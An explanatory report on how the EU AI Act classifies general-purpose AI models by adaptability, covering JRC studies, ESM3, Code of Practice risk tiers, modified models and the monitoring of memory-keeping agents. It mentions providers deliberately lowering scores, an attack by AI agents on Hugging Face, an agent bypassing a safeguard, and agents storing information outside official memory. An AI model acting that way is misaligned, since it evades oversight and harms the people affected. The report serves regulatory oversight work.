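In 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published a collection of six studies by outside experts to inform how the Commission applies the rules on general-purpose models. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. Three of them are directly about adaptability.

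*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) addresses when a model is general-purpose, which is a separate question from whether it poses systemic risk. It starts from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and selects four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; quantitative and logical reasoning; and "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction". The last covers generalizing from examples, learning from instructions or demonstrations, and accumulating knowledge.

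They recommend scoring each domain with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which uses over 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of each ability, so a question might rate 1 for attention and 4 for reasoning. The evaluator then runs the model being tested on the questions and plots its success rate against the demand level. The model's ability in a domain is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

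Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly at level 2 for learning, 65% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its learning ability is 4, the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. When measuring success at level 3, the evaluator leaves out any question that requires another ability above level 3, because the model might fail it for a different reason, such as bad arithmetic.

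Burden and colleagues would like each level to reflect what share of people can answer its questions, with level 3 corresponding to about one person in 1,000. They admit that nobody can test enough people to confirm this for the highest levels, so they suggest fitting a curve to human results on easier questions and extrapolating.

The definition of the learning domain fits Annex XIII well, but the measurement is less suitable. A question gets a high rating because answering it seems to require abstraction or generalization. The method has no control condition with an irrelevant manual, so a model that saw the question in training receives the same credit as one that worked out the answer from the context. However, the method allows new material, so an evaluator could, for example, use the same rubrics to rate the tasks in CL-bench and then test a model on them with and without their documents.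 This would produce a learning gain for each level of difficulty, which is more informative than either measure alone.

### Averages and thresholds

To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission would have to combine the four domain scores. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for attention, 0.8 for comprehension, 0.3 for learning and 0.8 for reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are three common ways to average these:

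arithmetic mean = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.70

geometric mean = (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.64

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.8) ≈ 0.58

With a threshold of 0.6, the model counts as general-purpose under the first two averages but not the third. The Commission could also set a pass mark for each domain and require a minimum number of passes. The table shows the learning score the model would need to qualify under each rule if its other three scores stayed the same.

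| Rule, with a threshold of 0.6 | Result for this model | Lowest learning score that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Qualifies | 0 |
| Geometric mean | Qualifies | 0.23 |
| Harmonic mean | Doesn't qualify | 0.33 |
| At least three of four domains pass | Qualifies | 0 |
| All four domains pass | Doesn't qualify | 0.6 |

Under two of the rules, this model would count as general-purpose even if it could not learn at all. Under the harmonic mean, a rise from 0.30 to 0.33 would change the result, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Under a strict rule, a poor learning score could also put a model with dangerous existing skills out of the Commission's reach, because the Commission can only designate general-purpose models.

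The choice of average made little difference for the 15 language models in the study, most of which were about equally good in every domain. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. These scores use ADeLe's own scale, which goes above 1. Burden and colleagues conclude that the threshold matters more than the formula, and they suggest that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest. However, they could not test how the choice would affect a model that is strong in most domains but poor at learning in use, because ADeLe does not isolate that kind of learning.

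The study deliberately leaves the threshold to the authorities, but it comments favourably on 4.0 as a level that models people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, would reach. However, GPT-4o falls just short at 3.90, as does Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters at 3.73, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes at 4.13. A cutoff of 4.0 would also be hard to reconcile with recital 98 of the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as displaying significant generality.

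### A single score and a reference model

In the second study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose running each model on several benchmarks and combining the results into one score. They use principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most across a set of models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this component can serve as a measure of general capability.

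Their example covers 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions in many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The resulting formula is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks, which gives a combined score of about 0.98. (The published figure, calculated with unrounded weights, is 0.99.) The study uses this score as an example threshold, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach it. The authorities would choose the reference model. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice than GPT-4o.

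One proposal is to save money by testing models in stages. In an example with illustrative figures, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next stage would set minimum scores of 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH. The full set of benchmarks would also include subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which models work as agents, but the example omits both.

Little in this basket measures adaptability. The proposed procedure for the four question benchmarks gives the model no worked examples, so the model has almost nothing to learn from during the test. The two agent benchmarks provide some feedback, because the model can run code and see the errors. But a model that fixes a bug after reading an error message may be using only techniques it already knew.

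Scores in the example can also depend heavily on the setup. DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The small and old Llama 2 (7B) has a MATH score of 0.733, slightly above that of OpenAI's o1-preview. This is almost certainly an error or one of the missing values that the researchers estimated. They acknowledge that their example is only a proof of concept with known failures.

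They recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and procedures every six months, which is probably the minimum frequency. A perfect score on all four benchmarks in the example gives only 4.90, so newer models will cluster near the top. The agent benchmarks have also become less informative. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

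A provider may also want its model to score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores on famous benchmarks would damage the provider's reputation, and that if the authorities get a better result with the methods the provider claims to have used, the authorities' result should take precedence. That rule would also work for tests of learning, but concern for reputation might not be a safeguard there, because customers are unlikely to notice a poor score on a test they have never heard of.

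### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

In the third study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that capability is an incomplete guide to risk. He points out that a model with middling general scores might still help with a cyber-attack, and that a highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour.

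Testing would happen in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first go through cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceed a capability threshold, show warning signs or are meant for high-risk uses would go on to expensive tests for specific dangers such as biological weapons.

The proposal is unclear about whether both triggers must apply. Vanschoren recommends classifying models on a "combination" of high-impact capabilities and harmful tendencies, which suggests that a model needs both. Elsewhere, he says safety benchmarks could catch models that are dangerous regardless of their general ability, which suggests that one is enough. The second reading would be harder to fit into the Act, because a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission would probably have to argue that such a model has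 an "impact equivalent" to that of the most advanced ones, as Article 51(1)(b) allows.

Safety benchmarks have their own gaps. Vanschoren describes the benchmarks for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage, and his main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which mainly measures autonomy. A benchmark of fixed harmful requests also reveals little about whether a model could learn a harmful task it can't yet do. A test of learning could fill this gap and provide evidence for both triggers if it used safe stand-ins for dangerous work, such as an invented network protocol in place of a real one.

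### Whether adaptability adds anything to general capability

If models that score well on ordinary benchmarks also learn well, the Commission could classify models without measuring adaptability separately. The Joint Research Centre studies offer some support for this. In the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues, a single component accounts for 69% of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks, compared with 25% if the benchmarks were unrelated. Removing any one benchmark leaves at least 95% of pairs of models in the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues also cite earlier work in which three components explained 97% of the variation, and other studies that found one to three dominant factors. In the study by Burden and colleagues, larger models generally scored higher in every domain, including learning.

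These figures are less decisive than they look. With four benchmarks, the first component would explain 69% of the variance if every pair had a correlation of about 0.59, which is only moderate. The true figure may be higher, since faulty results such as DeepSeek-R1's probably weakened the correlations. But the 33 models range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and o3-mini would score higher on almost any test, which raises the correlations. The Commission's difficult decisions will be about models close to the frontier, where differences are smaller and a single score may rank models less reliably.

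Above all, none of the four benchmarks tests learning against a control condition. The analysis shows that results from tests of existing knowledge and reasoning largely agree, but not whether results from a test of learning would agree with them.

Test results suggest that the ability to learn new tasks is partly independent of general capability. Inkling 2 Small did far better on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3, and some models were worse at learning from documents or experience than smaller or older models from the same company. But recent models from leading developers hold all the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3, which is what we would expect if a single general factor explained performance.

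Some of the disagreement may be measurement noise. If models' true learning gains have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 8 points, as in the test with 40 manuals, then only 100/(100 + 64), or 61%, of the variance in measured gains reflects real differences between models. Even if true learning gain depended entirely on general capability, the correlation between measured gain and general capability would be at most √0.61, or about 0.78. A correlation of 0.75 would therefore be poor evidence that adaptability is separate from general capability.

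A better test would take tasks that no model can do without the supplied material and split them into two halves. Researchers would use each model's general capability score to predict how much it gains from the material, then see which models beat the prediction on the first half. If the same models also beat it on the second half, adaptability adds information beyond the general score. If different models do, the first result was probably noise. None of the three studies includes such a test. Until someone runs one on a good range of models, it seems reasonable for the Commission to assess adaptability separately without assuming that it is independent of general capability.

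### ESM3, a model of proteins

The ESM3 family of models shows how much a classification can depend on questions other than adaptation. These models work with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest, which can produce a protein that doesn't exist in nature. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research. The larger ones, with 7 and 98 billion, are available only through a filtered API.

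In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also note that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind.

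Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, mainly because of how the Commission interprets "general-purpose". Its non-binding 2025 guidelines use two indicative criteria: training with more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language (or images or video from text). ESM3 doesn't produce human language, and the guidelines treat models built only for physical systems or weather as out of scope. The quickest remedy they propose is for the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly, accept ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it under Article 51(1)(b). They would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines.

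Even the compute criterion is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper attributes 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version. A common estimate, which Burden and colleagues also use, is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For 1.4 billion parameters and the reported 771 billion tokens, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21, well below the threshold of 10^23. Reaching the paper's figure would take about 165 passes through the data for the smallest version but fewer than three for the largest, so the figure probably belongs to the largest. The freely available model would then meet neither indicative criterion.

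The paper's main evidence of adaptability is that ESM3 handles many kinds of protein design and prediction "with minimal task-specific retraining". This is relevant to the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, although the wording implies some retraining. The range of tasks does not show that ESM3 gets better at an unfamiliar task when it is given information about it, and the paper reports no test of this.

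The argument about high-impact capabilities also has a gap. The Act compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models, while the paper relies on ESM3's potential contribution to an attack. "Impact equivalent" would be the more natural ground for designation, but it requires evidence of impact. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings of the seven steps on ESM3's documentation and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and not supported by measurements.

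This evidence is enough to justify asking whether the guidelines draw the line in the right place and carefully testing how much ESM3 helps someone with biological training. It doesn't yet justify a designation, and certainly not one based on adaptability. The Commission would also have to settle whether ESM3 is general-purpose before doing much else, since its powers to demand information and run evaluations apply to general-purpose models.

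### A small model that learns quickly

Adaptability matters more in the case of a hypothetical language model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the amount that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The model is clearly general-purpose, but its general capability score is a little below the reference model's. An independent evaluator keeps its weights fixed and tests it on 200 new tasks, each with its own manual. It solves 10% with an irrelevant manual and 62% with the right one. A leading model, trained with far more than 10^25 operations, solves 15% with an irrelevant manual and 60% with the right one. People with the right manual solve 85%.

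The smaller model gains 52 points and the leading one 45, for normalized gains of 0.69 (52/75) and 0.64 (45/70). The 7-point difference has a standard error of roughly 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance, and the evaluator can't claim that the smaller model learns better. But high-impact capabilities only have to "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the smaller model being about 4 points behind to 18 points ahead, which is good evidence that it at least roughly matches the leading model on this test.

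This result would justify an alert from the scientific panel, a request for the provider's own results and probably an evaluation by the Commission. It would also show something about the model that its training compute didn't, which is one reason for having a second route to classification. It wouldn't justify a designation by itself, because adaptability is one consideration within one of seven criteria and nothing in this test connects it to a specified risk.

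| Further finding | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|
| The model gains as much on safe stand-ins for cyber-attacks as on the original tasks | Stronger, because this connects learning to a specified risk |
| Much older models gain just as much on those stand-ins | Weaker, because the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models |
| With a better harness, the general capability score reaches the reference model's | Stronger, because the first score understated the model |
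| Practice on very similar tasks during training explains most of the gain | Weaker, because the gain may not extend to unfamiliar work |
| Thousands of businesses already use the model with access to their tools | Stronger, because reach and tools are also in Annex XIII |

A provider may have to decide whether to notify the Commission before the Commission classifies its model. The duty to notify applies to any model that meets point (a) of Article 51(1), and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model does. A provider could therefore have to notify the Commission of a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its own tests show that the model matches the most advanced ones. Recital 112 discusses notification mainly in terms of the compute threshold, so a provider could argue that it has no duty to notify below that threshold. That argument would be harder to make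 if the provider's own results showed that its model matched the leading models across several kinds of capability, including learning.

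## What a provider has to assess before and after release

Once a model counts as having systemic risk, its provider must assess and reduce that risk, and can show that it does so by following the Code of Practice. The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Signatories can consider a model's adaptability at several steps in assessing and reducing risk, but they mostly decide for themselves how much attention to give it.

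### From a list of sources to a scenario

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides risk identification into two parts. In the first, the provider lists risks the model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and analyses the nature and sources of each. One of those sources is "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks". In the second, the provider adds the four specified risks, which include cyber offence. Only the first part requires the provider to analyse sources. The provider must still use that information when it later models the specified risks, but the two steps are only loosely connected.

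The provider then writes scenarios for each risk, choosing how many and how detailed to make them. These scenarios are probably the best place to bring in adaptability, because "the model can learn new tasks" is too vague to test against a risk.

A provider assessing cyber offence might write a scenario in which a criminal group with two good programmers has broken into a water company's network and stolen the manual for its control software. The software is so obscure that it was not in the model's training data. The group gives the model the manual, and the model works out how to disrupt the plant.

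The scenario assumes that the model, given the right manual and a harness that two good programmers could build, can disrupt a simulated plant that uses an unfamiliar control protocol. The provider can test this assumption. To avoid teaching anyone to attack real plants, the evaluators invent 60 protocols, each with its own manual and simulated plant.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose the model succeeds on 3 of the 60 plants (5%) with an irrelevant manual and on 21 (35%) with the right one, while the provider's previous model succeeds on 4 (7%) with the right one. The comparison with the previous model matters because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

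For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires tiers that the provider can measure and that refer to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider in the example chose these tiers before the test:

| Tier | Success with the right manual | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 20% | Releases the model with its usual safeguards |
| 2 | 20% to 50% | Also filters requests and answers about control systems |
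| 3 | Above 50% | Gives access only to vetted customers |

A score of 35% falls in tier 2, but the provider also has to apply a safety margin for uncertainties, including weak elicitation and later improvements in capability. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 47%, so even its upper end is in tier 2. If the provider adds 10 points to that upper end because users may build a better harness, the figure becomes 57%, and only vetted customers get the model. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two providers with the same result could reach different decisions.

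The decision depends on the 35% success rate, not the 30-point learning gain, because an attack does a water company just as much harm if the model already knew the protocol. The gain helps show whether learning needs a separate test, which is most worthwhile when that test and an ordinary cyber test could lead to different decisions. If the model also succeeds on 35% of plants with well-known protocols, an ordinary test would have led to the same decision, but if it succeeds on only 10% of those plants, an ordinary test would have put it in tier 1.

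The provider also has to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The test supplies only part of that estimate, because it doesn't measure how many groups would try such an attack, how easily they could get a manual and network access, or how fast operators could restore the water supply. The Code accepts a qualitative estimate such as "moderate", so the final estimate may be much less precise than the test result.

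### What the AI Office receives

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report and the office agrees that it is acting in good faith. The full report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable, what margin it used, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. It includes the results of the relevant evaluations, how the evaluators elicited and scored the model's performance, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For a test of learning, the provider should supply samples with the right manual and with the irrelevant one, so that the office can see whether the model used the right manual.

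Independent external evaluators normally have to test the model too. One exception is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference that could materially increase the risk.

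This exception could let through a model that learns quickly. If the lightweight benchmarks consist of separate questions with fixed answers, two models may score the same even though one learns much better from a manual. A provider that has never tested learning would not know the difference. Adding even a small test, run with and without a manual, to the lightweight benchmarks would make this mistake less likely.

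### How much the Code leaves to the provider

The Code contains no separate test or threshold for adaptive learning. Its tiers apply to risks, while adaptive learning is only a source of risk, so a provider could probably follow the Code without reporting a learning gain.

This kind of discretion already causes problems in assessing biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also describes limited visibility into how providers respond to new findings before and after release. Evaluations of adaptability will probably be even harder to compare, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

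The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 set thresholds for particular dangers. Anthropic's main thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automated AI research. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's list included weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation and AI research. None had a threshold for learning new tasks as such. OpenAI did name "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an area for research, meaning a model that keeps itself running and acquires resources rather than one that learns a job from a manual. Companies revise these frameworks often, so an assessor should check the current versions.

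Tests for those thresholds may involve some learning. Companies report the results in a system card, a document describing a new model's tests and safeguards. But a result for autonomy or AI research is evidence of adaptive learning only if the card also reports a control condition.

Companies publish some results relevant to learning, but not always as part of a risk assessment. For example, OpenAI published its own ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol as part of a dispute over the harness, and didn't use the score to assign the model a risk tier.

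A provider may also know more than it publishes. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires public summaries of Model Reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets providers remove sensitive material. If a system card doesn't include a learning test, that is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office hasn't received one. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has set out how its safety work corresponds to the Code. A provider can do that without a separate test of learning, since the Code doesn't require one.

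### When a released model needs a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a provider has to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools, more compute at inference, new uses or integrations, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods. The measure therefore covers many changes that leave the weights the same. If a provider switched a released model from a basic harness to one that raised its score as much as the Provider Adapter raised Astra's, the provider would struggle to argue that the change was immaterial.

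When a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. When an update is needed for another reason, such as a discovery by users, the provider only has to finish the assessment within a "reasonable amount of time".

Providers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The first exception could be a problem for agents with memory, because a provider might regard its model as unchanged when the weights are the same, even though customers' agents have collected six months of notes and programs. Affordances probably include such memory, since the term covers a model's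 configuration and the context of its release, but the Code doesn't mention agent memory by name.

Incidents can also trigger reassessment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code goes beyond a duty to report harm. Under Measure 7.6, even a near miss involving a similar model can be a reason to update a Model Report. For example, if one company's agent learns to bypass a safeguard but is stopped in time, providers of similar agents may have to reassess their own.

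A provider has to monitor the model after release to notice any of this. Measure 3.5 suggests collecting user feedback, watching public forums and software repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. If the provider has its own products that run on the model, it has to monitor the model there too, because that is where the provider can most easily observe how the model uses memory. Every provider also has to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. The provider must not train on the evaluators' test inputs without permission, which helps keep the tasks new to the model.

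Memory that customers add is harder to track because the provider may never see it, especially if customers run the model on their own computers.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer or other company that modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which makes this test much closer to a measure of training than Measure 7.6 is. If the original provider develops the model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, from the start of its main training run until the end of its use.

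For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that uses 10^25 operations to modify this model would therefore exceed the limit only if it could neither find out nor estimate the original figure. That lower limit would change if the Act's threshold changed, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold as of April 2026.

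An agent that saves notes and programs uses computing power but doesn't train the model, so its modification compute is presumably zero, however much better it gets at its work. In SkillsBench, for example, expert instructions raised pass rates without training. But a company that retrained a model on a very large collection of old newspapers could exceed the limit without making the model more dangerous.

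The Commission's guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative and call for case-by-case assessment, which leaves some room for other evidence of a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one-third. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ in which duties may also depend on who has operational control of the resulting system. This might cover some companies that build memory around a model, but it is not a rule about memory itself.

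Such companies still have duties if they are providers of an AI system, especially if they use it in a high-risk field. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the purpose and risk class of agentic systems can be hard to determine, and that moving a system into a new field can change its class. An agent that learns new kinds of work may gradually move into a new field without anyone deciding that it should.

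### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

Compute is only a proxy for a modification's effect on a model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), part of the Joint Research Centre's collection, proposes measuring the change in behaviour instead and describes two direct measures.

The first compares the two models' capability profiles across the four ADeLe domains, one of which covers learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute differences between the scores. If a modification raises a model's learning score from 3.5 to 4.3 and two of the other scores by 0.1 each, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.0. Raising all four scores by 0.25 would give the same distance, so the total doesn't show whether learning in particular has changed. They also consider using only the largest difference,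 which would separate the two cases, at 0.8 and 0.25, but leave out the smaller changes.

The second measure compares answers to individual questions. It is called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, and it corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both versions of a model answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, which gives a chance agreement of about 65%. If they give the same answer 90% of the time, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, so the two versions behave differently even though their scores are identical. This simple version of CAPA uses only the chosen answers, while the full one uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

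Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, because a general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. They set no threshold for either measure and call that a policy choice. They also examine proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, cost and the amount of data, and conclude that experiments are needed to show how well each predicts a change in behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods, for example, achieve the same effect with far less compute than others. Their argument is a fair criticism of any rule based on compute alone, although the Joint Research Centre says the experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines.

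As it stands, the study would not solve the problem of memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat prompting, tools and surrounding software as separate from the model. They also argue that a chatbot that remembers facts about its user has only received different input, though one could say the system has adapted. The table compares the three approaches.

| Change | Model Report update under Measure 7.6 | One-third compute rule | Pacchiardi and colleagues |
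|---|---|---|---|
| The provider trains the model further | Yes, if the change is material | Not relevant, because it is still the same model | Counts as a modification |
| The provider adds tools or inference compute | Yes, if the change is material | Not relevant | Doesn't count |
| A customer does a little fine-tuning | Possibly, through changed use | The customer normally doesn't become a provider | Counts, and the result depends on behaviour |
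| A customer's agent collects notes and programs | Possibly, if the provider finds out | Probably doesn't register | Doesn't count |

An evaluator could still apply their measures to memory by comparing an agent that has its accumulated memory with a copy that has none. A broad capability profile might miss the difference, because the lessons an agent stores are often narrow. Questions or tasks from the agent's field would be more likely to detect it.

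### Monitoring an agent that keeps memory

Periodic retests give the most direct evidence. Suppose an agent solved 30 of 100 private tasks at release. Six months later, a copy with its accumulated memory solves 49 and a copy with an empty memory solves 31. Memory accounts for about 18 of the 19 extra tasks. If the copy with an empty memory had solved 45, most of the improvement would have come from something else, such as a new model version, a better harness or leaked tasks.

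The tasks should include some like the agent's daily work, some unlike it, and safe stand-ins for dangerous work. The evaluator should test copies of the agent and then delete them, because the agent may otherwise remember the test. Testing can be expensive. Running two copies on 100 tasks, with three attempts per task, takes 600 attempts. That would cost about $204,000 at the rate of Astra's cheaper ARC-AGI-3 run, roughly $340 per game, although most tasks should cost far less. A retest also covers only the memories that the evaluator samples. Thousands of customers may each have different memories, many containing personal data or trade secrets that the provider has no right to copy.

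Logs are a cheaper way to decide which agents to retest. A provider or customer can record when an agent takes on a type of task that the original assessment didn't cover, when it saves a new program, and how often it reuses saved programs. Someone has to review the alerts, and users lose some privacy even if the logs contain only summaries. The main weakness is that software can sort tasks only into types that somebody has thought of. It may classify a new and dangerous task as "data analysis", or miss a dangerous job that someone has split into harmless pieces. Logs are also a less reliable record of what an agent learned than of what it attempted, and the provider won't have any if the customer runs the model privately.

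Limits on storage can prevent some harm without anyone having to detect it first. An operator can give notes an expiry date, keep each customer's memory separate, ban stored passwords, and require a person to approve new programs before the agent reuses them. Review works better for programs than for notes, whose effects are harder to predict. But strict limits discard useful learning, perhaps most of the 18 tasks in the example. An agent with access to ordinary files or email can also save information for itself outside the official memory. Automatic deletion can destroy evidence, and signatories have to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, so an operator should save a protected copy of the memory when something goes wrong.

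A provider can connect this monitoring to the Code through its Model Report, which must state when the provider's case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. For example, the report could say that the case fails if accumulated memory raises success on the simulated water plants by more than 10 points. Under Measure 7.6, meeting such a condition is a ground for updating the report, so a retest showing a larger gain would lead to a new assessment even though nobody had trained the model or changed its harness.
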